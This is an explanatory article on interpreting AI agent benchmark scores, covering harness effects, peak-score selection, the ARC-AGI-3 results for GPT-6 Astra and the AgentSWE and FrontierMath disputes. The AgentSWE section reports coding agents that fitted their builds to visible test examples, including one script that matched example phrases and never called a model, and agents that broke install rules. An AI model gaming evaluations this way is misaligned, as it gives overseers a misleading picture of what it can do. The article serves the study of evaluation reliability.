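# How to read peak benchmark scores and verifiable-log claims for AI agents

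## What an agent benchmark score measures

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task in many steps. At each step it takes an action, such as reading a file, running a command or clicking through a web page, and uses the result to choose the next action. An agent benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with an automatic check of whether the agent solved each one. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved.

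Developers publish these percentages when they release a model, and buyers, investors and researchers compare them. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) observe in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that companies now compete over which model is best largely in press releases and blog posts instead of peer-reviewed papers, and that each company picks the benchmarks it highlights. The published number is often a peak score, the best result the developer obtained across several settings, versions or runs. Some developers also say that they log everything their agents do and that outsiders can verify the logs.

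### One task, from instructions to grade

Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide by the company that makes the Claude models, includes a small coding task in which the agent must repair a login system that lets people in when the password field is empty. In the format described in *Task Structure*, from the agent-testing framework Harbor, this task would be a folder. The folder would contain plain-language instructions, a recipe for a container (a sealed-off virtual computer) with the faulty code inside, a settings file that sets limits, and a test script. Harbor's sample settings file allows the agent 120 seconds, one processor and about two gigabytes of memory.

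A model only produces text, so it needs software called a harness, or scaffold, to open a file. The harness sends the model the instructions, a list of tools and the conversation so far. The model outputs a request, such as one to read a file in the folder with the login code. The harness parses the request, runs it in the container, appends the output to the conversation and sends it all back. This repeats with a request to edit a line, then one to run the project's tests, and so on. The complete record of these messages, tool calls and outputs is called the run's trajectory.

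An agent's benchmark score depends heavily on the harness as well as the model. The harness determines whether the model gets another try after a malformed request and when the run stops. It also cuts or summarises the conversation when it grows too long for the model to take in. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) go through the agent's loop and find a harness decision at every step.

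When the loop ends, the container holds a changed copy of the code, and the grader examines that final state, not the agent's last message. In Anthropic's example, a flight-booking agent ends with "Your flight has been booked", but the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database. For the login task, one test checks that the system rejects an empty password and another that it rejects a missing one. If both pass, the test script writes a 1 into a reward file, and otherwise a 0. Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, works this way. According to *Terminal-Bench 2.0* in Inspect Evals, a collection of ready-to-run benchmarks, the agent gets one attempt at each task and must pass all of that task's tests. The score is the number of ones divided by 89.

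A zero in the reward file has several possible causes. The model may have misread the code, the harness may have dropped the crucial file from the conversation, or the 120-second time limit may have run out. The grader can also be wrong. Anthropic mentions an audit of Terminal-Bench that found tasks asking for a script without saying where to save it, while the tests looked for it in one particular place.

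An agent benchmark score depends on the model, the harness, the other run conditions (effort setting, time limit, hardware, number of attempts), the task set and the grader. Zhang and colleagues point out that people read the same score as a property of the model, as a measure of the field's progress, and as a property of the agent, meaning the model and harness together. Only the last reading is well defined without further information. Changing the harness can change the score considerably. They cite Claude Opus 4.5 scoring 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with one harness and 55.4% with another.

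In an extreme case, very little of an agent's benchmark score may come from the model. Zhang, Motaali and colleagues (2026), in *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks*, write a score as a function S(m, c, j) of the model m, the scaffold c and the scorer j. They audited ComtradeBench, which requires an agent to collect trade records from an unreliable data service. Two frontier models had each scored 97.5 out of 100, but a simple script with no language model scored 96.8. The harness was retrying failed requests, removing duplicates and submitting the result on its own. The grader checked the submission's format without comparing its contents with the right answer, so invented records earned the same grade as correct ones. When the researchers made the models handle the harness's steps themselves and also graded submissions against the true records, eight models' scores ranged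 from 0 to 0.974 out of 1. Making only one of these changes left the ranking uninformative.

Published reports often omit the information a reader would need to spot such a problem. Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026), in *What Twelve LLM Agent Benchmark Papers Disclose About Themselves*, began with two reports whose scores for nominally the same model differed by about ten points on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real software bugs. The reports had used different harnesses, and the official harness had changed version in the meantime. After an afternoon of reading, Moghadasi and Ghaderi still did not know which score to cite. They then rated the papers behind eight well-known agent benchmarks for disclosure, and the average was 0.38 out of 1. None of the eight papers gave the cost of a run or the exact software image the agent worked in. The average is rough because one person did the rating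 in a single pass, and because these papers introduce benchmarks rather than announce products.

### Who has seen the tasks, and who ran the test

If a model's training data included the tasks or their answers, a high score may reflect memorization, a problem called contamination. A held-out test set, which the developer cannot see, guards against this, but some sets are more secret than others. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the ARC-AGI reasoning benchmarks, distinguishes public, semi-private and fully private sets. Anyone can download a public set. A semi-private set is unpublished, but the owner sends its tasks to companies' servers to test their models, because the companies do not hand the models over. A fully private set never leaves the owner's control. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) lists 120 semi-private and 120 private evaluation tasks for ARC-AGI-2, and acknowledges that the semi-private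 ones carry some risk of leakage. Most scores for commercial models on "hidden" tasks come from semi-private sets.

It also matters who ran the test. When developers test their own models, they choose the harness, the settings and when to stop trying. Outside evaluators may still depend on the developer for access to the model. ARC Prize recognises a score as verified only if it comes from ARC Prize's official process on the hidden set.

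Developers' own numbers are not necessarily inflated. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs many benchmarks itself, compared developers' figures on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, with its own results. Most agreed closely, and systematic over-estimation was rare. But GPQA is a question-and-answer test, which gives developers far fewer choices in how to run it than an agent benchmark does.

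### Why the best of several runs is too high

Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same agent can solve a task in one run and fail it in the next. An agent that solves each of 89 tasks with probability 0.7 scores 70% on average. The standard deviation of a single run, which is the typical distance from that average, is √(0.7 × 0.3 / 89), or about 4.9 percentage points. The highest of five draws from a bell curve is on average 1.16 standard deviations above the mean. So if the developer runs the agent five times and publishes the best result, the published score averages about 75.6%, even though the agent hasn't improved.

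Real tasks vary in difficulty, which shrinks the gain from picking the best run. Suppose the agent always solves 50 of the 89 tasks, never solves 14, and solves the remaining 25 half the time. The average is almost the same, at 70.2%, but only the results on those 25 tasks change between runs. The standard deviation falls to 2.8 points, and the gain from picking the best of five runs falls to about 3.3 points.

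| Runs, best one published | Every task at 0.7 | 50 always, 14 never, 25 half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.0% | 70.2% |
| 2 | 72.7% | 71.8% |
| 5 | 75.6% | 73.5% |
| 10 | 77.5% | 74.5% |
| 20 | 79.1% | 75.5% |

Measurements look more like the right-hand column. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases. The agent passed 15 every time, failed one every time and had mixed results on the other 16. The largest data set is from *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026), which ran three models in two harnesses at two randomness settings, ten times each, on SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of ten identical runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points. One agent averaged 31.4% with a standard deviation of 1.0 point. If all 500 tasks had been equally hard for it, the standard deviation would have been about 2.1 points.

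Setting the randomness to zero did not make runs consistent, because small numerical differences in the computing hardware remain. In one pair of runs, the model produced the same first 93 tokens (word fragments), then wrote "Let me search" in one and "Let me check" in the other. The first run then patched the wrong place and failed, while the second succeeded. The team estimates that a tester needs about nine runs of each agent to reliably detect a true difference of two points.

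Statisticians call the upward bias the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the prize. It also arises when a developer tries different settings instead of repeating one, although some of the gain may then be real, since one setting can be better. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) measured a consistent upward bias when testers tune a system on a benchmark and report the winning configuration's score on the same data. In principle, developers can correct the bias with little effort by running the winner again and publishing the second result. Readers of a leaderboard make a further selection when they look at the top. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) notes that among models that are equally good on average, those near the top of a table tend to have inflated scores and those near the bottom deflated ones.

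More runs do not remove every kind of uncertainty. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the tasks in a benchmark as a sample from a much larger pool and splits the variance of a score in two:

Var(score) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]) / n

Here n is the number of tasks, x is the agent's true success rate on a task, and σ² is the run-to-run variance on that task. The first term reflects which tasks the benchmark contains, and the second reflects luck on those tasks. In the uneven example above, the choice of tasks accounts for a standard deviation of 3.95 points and luck for 2.81, which combine to 4.85. A hundred repeat runs would reduce the luck to 0.28 but leave the 3.95 unchanged. The formula also assumes that the tasks are a random draw. Benchmark designers usually pick them by hand, so the agent's success on other work could differ by more than the formula allows.

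### Solved once, or solved every time

Pass@k is the probability that an agent solves a task at least once in k attempts, and pass^k is the probability that it solves the task in all k attempts. If an agent has a 70% chance of success on each attempt, pass@3 is 1 − 0.3³, or 97.3%, and pass^3 is 0.7³, or 34.3%. An announcement could therefore correctly give the same agent's score as 97%, 70% or 34%. In the uneven example the two figures are much closer, at 80.8% and 59.7%, because the agent gets the same result on most tasks however often it tries.

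Bjarnason and colleagues estimate pass@k and pass^k for each task from m recorded runs, of which c succeeded. The estimate of pass@k is 1 − C(m−c, k)/C(m, k) and that of pass^k is C(c, k)/C(m, k), where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. They then average each estimate over the tasks. One of their agents solved 34.4% of tasks on a first attempt, with a pass@5 of 52.9% and a pass^5 of 15.5%.

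Pass@k is informative for a programmer who has good tests and can throw failed attempts away. An agent that issues refunds to customers has to be right each time, so it needs a measure that requires every attempt to succeed. Both measures differ from a peak score, which is the best of several whole runs. If an agent has a 70% chance of passing each task, the best of five runs averages 75.6%, while pass@5 is 99.8%. A peak score is also little evidence of consistency. In *SaaS-Bench*, a test of agents on business software, an Opus model and a Qwen model had the same best single-run score of 0.80, but the Qwen model's scores varied so much between runs that *SaaS-Bench* (2026) calls its peak not reproducible.

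### The private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-known dispute about reporting only the highest of several scores concerns Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard for chatbots rather than agents. Visitors type a question and vote for the better of two answers from unnamed models, and a statistical model turns the votes into ratings. In April 2025, Singh, Nan and colleagues reported in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that some companies could test many unreleased versions there and publish the rating of only one. They counted 27 private variants from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, and 10 from Google between January and March 2025.

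The researchers entered two identical copies of one model to see how selection alone could affect ratings. The copies were rated 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model were rated 1059 and 1097. The researchers disclosed that several of them worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the board.

LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the error margins of the identical copies overlapped, that any company could enter as many variants as capacity allowed, and that its testing policy had been public since March 2024. It estimated that selection adds about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and that this gain shrinks towards zero as new votes come in. The first point is right but does not answer the criticism, because even when chance explains the gap, a company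 can benefit from it by publishing the higher score. LMArena has the better case on the size of the effect, because the larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* came from a simulation whose result depends on the spread the researchers assumed.

A related problem surfaced the same month. LMArena said that the Llama 4 version on its leaderboard was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made that clearer (quoted in Willison, 2025).

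Some of the rules have since changed. *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), the policy of the renamed site Arena as of April 2026, requires a company that gets an early listing to confirm in writing that the tested model is the one it will release. A score from anonymous testing is preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release, and the site keeps a public list of retired models. Companies may still test several variants and receive the results privately. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withholding scores and a strict, public limit on variants, but the policy includes neither. New votes correct the published rating over time, but a lucky peak score on a fixed agent benchmark stands until someone runs the agent again.

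### Two questions for any claim

For each of the following cases from 2024 to 2026, the reader can ask exactly what the developer claimed and what evidence could have shown the claim to be false.

An announcement that an agent solved 67 of 89 tasks, or 75.3%, can be read as several different claims. The narrowest is that one run under stated conditions produced that result. An outsider could check this for errors by regrading the saved trajectories. If the claim is that the agent usually scores about 75%, five new runs averaging 70% would be strong evidence against it. Showing that the model is better than a rival's requires testing both models in the same harness, and a claim about this kind of work in general requires testing on tasks the developer has never seen. Similarly, a seal on a log can show that nobody altered the entries, but not that the harness recorded everything the agent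 did.

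## GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3: one model, two scores

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The same day, ARC Prize published two scores for it, 62.7% and 99.9%, on a benchmark of small puzzle games (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize ran both tests itself on the same semi-private games. The tests differed mainly in the harness, and one harness preserved much more of the model's earlier reasoning from move to move.

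### The games and how ARC Prize scores them

The foundation's paper *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes the format of the games. Each game has several levels and takes place on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player makes one move at a time and sees the result before making the next. A move is a press of one of five keys, an undo or a click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win, so the player has to experiment. Later levels combine the mechanics of earlier ones. The designers left out words, numbers and familiar symbols, and tried to make every game unlike existing video games, so that recalled knowledge would help little.

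Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them finished on their first attempt. This is what ARC Prize means when it says humans can solve 100% of the games. Many individual testers did much worse than that.

The score depends on how many moves the AI system needs compared with people. For each completed level it is

S = min(1.15, h/a)²

where a is the number of moves the system made and h is the human baseline, roughly the median among people who completed the level. Reasoning between moves costs nothing. If the baseline is 10 moves and the system takes 20, it earns 25% for that level, and if it takes 100 it earns 1%. The squaring penalises trial and error.

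Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first level has a weight of 1/15 and the last has 5/15, so a system that matches the baseline on the first three levels and then gets stuck earns 6/15, or 40%. A game's score cannot exceed the weighted share of levels completed, and the benchmark score is the average over all games. A score of 99.9% therefore means the system finished almost every level in about as few moves as the baseline, or fewer. It may still have used more moves than the baseline on some levels, because an especially efficient level partly compensates for an inefficient one in the same game.

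ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones and 55 fully private ones. When ARC Prize launched the benchmark in March 2026, the best commercial model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on the semi-private games.

### What each harness keeps

Current models generate visible replies, which a harness sends back to the model at each step, and private reasoning, which the user does not see. The two harnesses handle the private reasoning differently.

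In ARC Prize's standard harness, the model starts each turn with a short instruction to win the game, along with the record of recent turns and the current grid. It reasons privately, then writes a visible reply that must contain an action and can contain notes. If a structured reply is invalid, the harness tries again, according to ARC Prize's *Benchmarking Tooling (BETA)*. Otherwise, the harness plays the move and adds the reply and the new grid to the record. It discards the private reasoning.

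OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the harness also drops the oldest messages once the record exceeds 175,000 characters. A grid has 4,096 cells, so the record holds at most about 42 grids. Suppose the model works out on its twelfth move that pushing a certain block opens a gap in a wall. To keep that discovery, the model must write it in its visible reply, then copy it into later replies before the harness drops that reply.

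The other harness, which ARC Prize calls the provider adapter, uses the model developer's own features for managing long conversations. For Astra, these are retained reasoning and compaction. Retained reasoning lets the model see its private reasoning from earlier moves. When the conversation grows too long, compaction replaces the old material with a summary instead of deleting it. The discovery about the block can then last for the whole game even if the model never mentions it in a reply.

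Retained reasoning makes the run harder to inspect. ARC Prize publishes replays of every move, but it cannot see the reasoning that the adapter passes along. An outsider can confirm how many moves Astra took to win a level, but cannot read all the reasoning behind them.

### The dispute in July 2026

ARC Prize used a bare harness for its official leaderboard, giving every model the same short prompt and no tools, because of tests it ran before the launch. It had researchers build harnesses using three public games, then tested them on the rest of the public set. In a variant of one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% without a harness and 97.1% with one from Duke University. In another game, it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. *ARC-AGI-3* concludes that a harness built for particular games does not carry over to unfamiliar ones, and that a score achieved with such a harness partly reflects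 the intelligence of the people who designed it.

OpenAI objected on 29 July. Its model GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 7.8% on the semi-private games and 13.3% on the public ones. OpenAI reran the public games with retained reasoning and compaction, and the score rose to 38.3% with about a sixth of the output text. OpenAI noticed that the model had to work out the game again at every move with the official harness. It had access to its past moves and brief notes, but not to the plans behind them. It spent less time on each move and followed more coherent strategies when its reasoning was retained.

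The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* quotes a reply from François Chollet, who designed the benchmark and co-founded ARC Prize. He ruled out harnesses built for the benchmark or containing knowledge of its format, but accepted general-purpose settings that the developer had not made for ARC-AGI-3 and that every customer could use. He acknowledged that different settings for different companies create "a potential parity issue", but considered this acceptable if the report states the settings and the cost.

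OpenAI's two settings meet Chollet's condition because the company already used them in ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex, and they contain no hints about the games. But OpenAI ran the experiment itself, on public games, and sells the interface it recommended. ARC Prize's own tests of Astra in September did not have those weaknesses.

### Twelve runs of GPT-6 Astra

ARC Prize ran Astra with both harnesses at six effort levels, which control how much private reasoning the model generates. The last column gives the difference between the two harnesses' scores at each effort level.

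| Effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider adapter | Cost | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 | 61.5 |
| low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 | 80.5 |
| medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 | 59.8 |
| high | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 | 45.1 |
| xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 | 39.1 |
| max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 | 35.9 |

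Both headline scores are peak scores, since each is the best of six. OpenAI's launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, states that its evaluation scores are "the maximum at any effort". The technology news site TNW found evidence that OpenAI chose the higher score. Its article *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that a draft sent to journalists before the launch gave 98.6%, which matches the run at max effort. The published 99.9% matches the run at high effort.

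That change added 1.3 points. Choosing among effort levels cannot explain the gap between the two harnesses, because the adapter's worst result is 34 points above the standard harness's best. At equal effort, the gap is at least 35.9 points.

Luck is not a plausible explanation either. The adapter scored above 96% in all six runs, and one lucky run could not have produced that pattern. The runs were not exact repeats, because the effort varied. ARC Prize's policy is to use a single run instead of an average, so differences of a point or two among the adapter scores may well be chance and are not evidence that high effort beats max effort.

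Effort matters much more in the standard harness, where the score rises from 17.5% at low to 62.7% at max. But the model scored higher with no private reasoning than at low effort. This may be because a model without private reasoning has to work through the problem in its visible reply, which the harness keeps. At low effort, some of that work may go into the private reasoning, which the harness discards. Nobody has tested this explanation, and with one run at each level, the higher score could also be partly chance.

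The adapter was cheaper at every effort level. ARC Prize found that it used 49% fewer tokens on the pairs of game and effort level that both harnesses solved. Over all the runs, it was about 3.7 times as fast. With the adapter, higher-effort runs also cost less, perhaps because better planning reduced the number of moves. All twelve runs exceeded the $10,000 per-run limit in ARC Prize's testing policy, so the policy does not fully describe how the foundation tested Astra.

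### Scores that do not belong side by side

OpenAI's launch table put Astra's 99.9% next to 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI disclosed in a footnote that Astra had run with OpenAI's harness and two changed settings. Sol's score came from the standard harness, so the gap reflected both a better model and a better harness. TNW, which admitted repeating the comparison in its launch coverage, points out that the like-for-like figures are 62.7% and 7.8%. That is still an eightfold increase within six weeks of the July dispute. The closest available figure for Sol with OpenAI's settings is the 38.3% from July, but that came from the public games.

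Public and semi-private scores are easy to confuse. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5. It also described 30.2% as four times the previous record, which was Sol's 7.8% on the semi-private games. The article therefore almost certainly compared Sol's public score with Opus 5's semi-private one. The two scores also came from different harnesses.

A score of 100% on the public games can mean very little. To demonstrate this, ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on every public game by replaying human moves. The software company Agno also reached 100% on public games, but its *arc agi arcade* discloses that the agent used lessons saved from earlier runs. With those lessons, the agent was no longer playing the games for the first time, which is what the benchmark is meant to test.

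Schema is a harness with which a model writes each game's rules as a program, checks the program against what happens and uses it to plan. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that it scored 99% with two Claude models and 95.35% with GPT-5.6 Sol. They disclose that they reran every game that scored below 80 with a stronger model or a higher effort setting, and kept the better result. Selecting results this way raises the score, but it could hardly account for Sol's whole increase from 13.3% to 95.35%. Schema may be an advance in harness design, but all of its scores come from public games, and ARC Prize has not verified them.

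Readers cannot confidently convert a public score into a semi-private one, or the reverse, because ARC Prize's documents conflict on which games are harder. In its paper, ARC Prize describes the public games as materially easier. In its current testing policy, it describes them as harder and tells submitters to expect higher semi-private scores. Sol's results with the standard harness, 13.3% on public games and 7.8% on semi-private ones, fit the paper's description.

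An older dispute concerned a change of model rather than harness. In December 2024, ARC Prize tested a preview of OpenAI's o3 on ARC-AGI-1, the first benchmark in the series, in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids. The preview scored 75.7% on the semi-private tasks, and 87.5% when it used about 172 times as much computation. OpenAI released o3 in April 2025, and ARC Prize measured 41% at low effort and 53% at medium. It did not publish a high-effort score because too many of those requests failed. OpenAI confirmed that the released model was not the one ARC Prize had tested.

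The December scores were accurate for the preview, but a customer who took 87.5% as a description of the product would have been badly wrong. Customers can buy the Astra model that scored 99.9% and switch on the same two settings, but a developer who connects it to a harness that discards its reasoning should expect a result closer to Astra's lower score.

### A common harness or the provider's own

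ARC Prize now reports results from both harnesses, each with its own label. The argument for the standard harness is that when all models use the same minimal setup, a difference in score is more likely to come from the models. ARC Prize also believes that a future general intelligence should be able to solve the games under these conditions, deciding for itself what to write down. Astra took notes with some skill, inventing a compact notation to record where objects were, how they interacted and which moves should come next.

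But the same interface can handicap some models more than others. OpenAI trains its models to work with their earlier reasoning still in the conversation, so a harness that deletes it removes something they depend on and might hurt them more than another company's model. The standard harness also makes the comparison with people less fair, because human testers could remember why they had made their last move.

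The score from the provider's harness is usually the better guide for someone deciding whether to use Astra, because that harness resembles the way OpenAI runs the model in its own products. But this score also depends on the company's context features. If one company's model outscores a rival's and each uses a different adapter, the cause could be the model or the software that summarises its history. Chollet's condition excludes harnesses designed for the games, but the adapters it allows can still differ between companies.

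The November 2026 results show how much the choice of harness affects a comparison. TecStudio (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor model, was the first to reach 100%, which it did with the provider adapter. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) gives its score with the standard harness as 70.3%, behind 81.2% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 49.8% with the standard harness and 97.5% with an adapter, so GPT-6.2 Astra leads it by 20.5 points with the standard harness and by 2.5 with adapters.

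Adapter scores are now too close to the maximum to show much further progress. Between September and November, Astra's adapter score could rise only from 99.9% to 100%, while its standard score rose from 62.7% to 70.3%. The standard harness is currently more useful for telling the leading models apart, even though few customers would run a model that way.

The adapter result is more useful for judging whether Astra can learn these games, but the standard result is the one to use for comparing it with Fable 5.2, because both models have published scores under that condition. Neither number is Astra's "true" score, and a later section covers how much harnesses change results on many other benchmarks.

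### Why 99.9% is not proof of general intelligence

The adapter result is good evidence that Astra can work out the rules and goals of unfamiliar games without instructions and play them efficiently. Astra finished nearly all the levels in dozens of games that ARC Prize had kept unpublished. At max effort, it scored 98.6% and used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, with an average of 51.7% fewer per level. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to remain less efficient than people even after they learned to finish the games, and it acknowledges that Astra has closed that gap.

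The human baseline is also fairly demanding because it leaves out people who failed to complete a level. OpenAI estimated from ARC Prize's published logs that the average tester would score 48% on the public games. If the semi-private games are about as hard for people, Astra scored well above a typical member of the public.

"Efficient" here refers only to the number of moves. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $342 a game. ARC Prize paid its human testers about $12.78 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved. The price of running a model may fall quickly, so this cost gap is weak evidence about what AI will be able to do, but it matters to anyone who reads the score as general parity with people.

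ARC Prize defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. When it launched ARC-AGI-3, it said that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it repeated this when Astra came close to one. The games have fixed rules and definite goals, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Work outside the benchmark often has none of these properties. Mike Knoop, another co-founder, wrote that "we lack evidence to call this AGI yet", according to TNW. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, called the result impressive. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) wrote that the key unknown was how robust the ability to build models of unfamiliar worlds would be.

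OpenAI's own launch table gives some reason for that caution. Astra improved greatly on several other tests, including one of command-line scientific work, where it scored 64.6% against Sol's 22.4%. But on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many benchmarks, it scored 61.2 against Sol's 60.9, almost no change despite an eightfold gain on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness.

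A developer that never sees the hidden games could still raise its score by generating many similar games and training a model on them. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened, deliberately or not, with its two earlier benchmarks. As evidence, *ARC-AGI-3* cites a reasoning trace in which Google's Gemini 3 used the benchmark's numbering of colours, although the prompt had not mentioned it. ARC Prize made the private games differ from the public ones to reduce this risk. There is no comparable evidence against Astra, but a high score on hidden games cannot rule out such training. OpenAI's statement that its changes did not target ARC-AGI-3 covers the two harness settings, not the training data.

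ARC Prize has since begun work on ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to launch in early 2027. Faisal reports that its tasks will require a system to create new ideas instead of applying known ones.

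## AgentSWE and FrontierMath: what held-out tests reveal

ARC Prize kept its test games unpublished so nobody could fit a system to them. Without that protection, scores can be very misleading. In an October 2026 experiment, some agents scored 90 or more out of 100 on examples their builders had worked with, but averaged 9.9 on new cases.

### The AgentSWE experiment

*AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 25 tasks that involved building or improving another agent. Ten required creating a new agent, ten required adding features to an existing one, and five required achieving a higher score on an existing benchmark. Five models each attempted the ten creation tasks once, for a total of 50 attempts.

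In one creation task, the builder had to produce an agent that translates scientific PDFs and displays the original and the translation side by side. The builder received written requirements and two examples, one of which asked for a Chinese translation of a four-page note with one scanned page. It had eight hours and could submit up to ten versions, receiving a score and feedback on the examples each time. The researchers then froze the agent and ran it on six new cases, including a Japanese translation of a two-column paper with a paragraph that ran across two pages. The written requirements covered everything in the new cases, but the examples didn't cover all of it.

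Eleven of the 50 attempts finished with at least 90 on the examples but averaged 9.9 on the new cases. All 50 attempts averaged 11.2 on the new cases, and 20 scored zero. Eight of those zeros came from Qwen3.6, the weakest of the five models, but the best model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, averaged only 19.1.

### Crashes, overfitting and broader tests

A zero on hidden cases can be a sign of overfitting, which means fitting a system so closely to its examples that it does poorly on anything else. But an agent also got zero if it crashed, ran out of time or produced no readable output. In Wang and colleagues' records of 270 runs on new cases, 157 (58%) failed in one of these ways. Some causes had little to do with the examples, such as agents trying to install software in a folder where the rules forbade it.

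Crashes do not explain all the low scores. The published results imply that the 113 runs that got past these checks averaged about 27 out of 100. Wang and colleagues do not give the same breakdown for the eleven attempts that had reached 90, so it is unclear how much of the drop in those scores came from crashes.

Overfitting can also cause crashes. Qwen3.6 wrote a database analysis agent as a 2,073-line script that never called a language model. The script searched for phrases from the two examples and ran queries written for them. Its score on the examples rose from 38 to 99 and ended at 96. On the new cases, five of the six runs stopped after a hundredth of a second with the message "Unknown case type: None", and the sixth looked for a table that did not exist. A crash count includes all six as failures to run, even though overfitting caused them.

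The new cases were also designed to be broader than the examples, which lowers the hidden score further. The five benchmark tasks avoid this problem because the visible and hidden cases came from the same pool and the builder started with a working agent. The average gain was 13.1 points on visible cases and 1.8 on hidden ones. On PinchBench, a test of office work, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote special instructions for the categories it had seen. Its agent gained 59.4 points on the visible cases and lost 15.1 on the hidden ones, doing worse on 20 of the 40 and better on 6.

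Wang and colleagues found that in 14 of these 25 attempts, builders had fitted their agents to the visible cases. The winner's curse also contributed, because each builder's final version was the one with the best visible score. In 19 attempts, that version led the runner-up by at most one solved case.

In a further experiment, the newly built agents had 1,500 seconds per case instead of 600. They averaged 70.3 on the examples and 31.5 on the hidden cases, and 20 of the 60 hidden runs produced no valid result. If those 20 were scored as zero, the other 40 averaged about 47, which is still more than 20 points below the average on the examples.

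Reading the code would not have exposed the weak agents. A model that reviewed the source code without running it gave agents that scored zero on the hidden cases an average of 44.2, compared with 45.8 for the rest, with Qwen3.6 excluded.

The results are less reliable for ranking the models as agent builders. In the main experiment, each model built each agent only once. When GPT-5.6 Sol made three attempts at one of the editing tasks, the hidden scores were 32.8, 33.3 and 90.5. The same model drafted the task materials and graded the creation tasks, which could have favoured its own agents, although it averaged only 13.7 on those tasks. Neither weakness plausibly explains an 80-point drop across eleven attempts.

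### FrontierMath: 25% in December, 10% in April

A better-known dispute over hidden tasks concerns FrontierMath, a set of unpublished mathematics problems from Epoch AI. Some of the problems would take a specialist several days. In Epoch AI's version of the test, the model can run Python code and submits a short program that returns the answer, which a computer checks.

OpenAI demonstrated its o3 model in December 2024. According to Fortune (2025), o3 scored "a shade over 25%" on FrontierMath, while Epoch AI reported that earlier models scored below 2%.

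OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath, and many of the mathematicians who wrote problems for it did not know this. After criticism, Epoch AI published the terms in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It had the statements and solutions for all but 50, and would receive only the statements for those 50. Epoch AI was still finalising this withheld set when it published the terms, so the set could not have been used to check the December score.

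OpenAI had verbally agreed with Epoch AI not to train models on the problems. Epoch AI's lead mathematician, Elliot Glazer, believed the score was legitimate, but Search Engine Journal quotes him as adding that "we can't vouch for them until our independent evaluation is complete".

OpenAI released o3 in April 2025. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* dates Epoch AI's own result to 18 April. The released model scored about 10%.

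### Why the two scores differed

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests three reasons: OpenAI may have used a more powerful harness, more computing power or a different set of problems. The model OpenAI released was also not the one it had demonstrated.

The choice of problems can explain only part of the gap. OpenAI's result may have come from an earlier set of 180 problems, while Epoch AI used 290. A score of 25% on 180 problems means 45 correct answers. If the larger set included all 180 and the same system failed all 110 added problems, it would still have scored 45/290, or 15.5%. Chance is an even weaker explanation, since the 15-point gap is about four times its standard error.

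The model had certainly changed, as it had in the dispute over o3's ARC-AGI-1 scores. According to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), OpenAI also indicated that the released version offered less compute per question.

The strongest evidence is for a difference in computing. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, said in December that o3 scored over 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that the model did a great deal of computation on each question. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* adds that OpenAI's December results included a lower score, which matched the one Epoch AI later found. The preview model had therefore scored about 10% under less generous conditions, and the difference in conditions could explain the whole gap without any change of model.

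The harness may also have contributed. *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results* reports that o3-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, scored 20% with eight tries at each problem and 32% with a Python tool.

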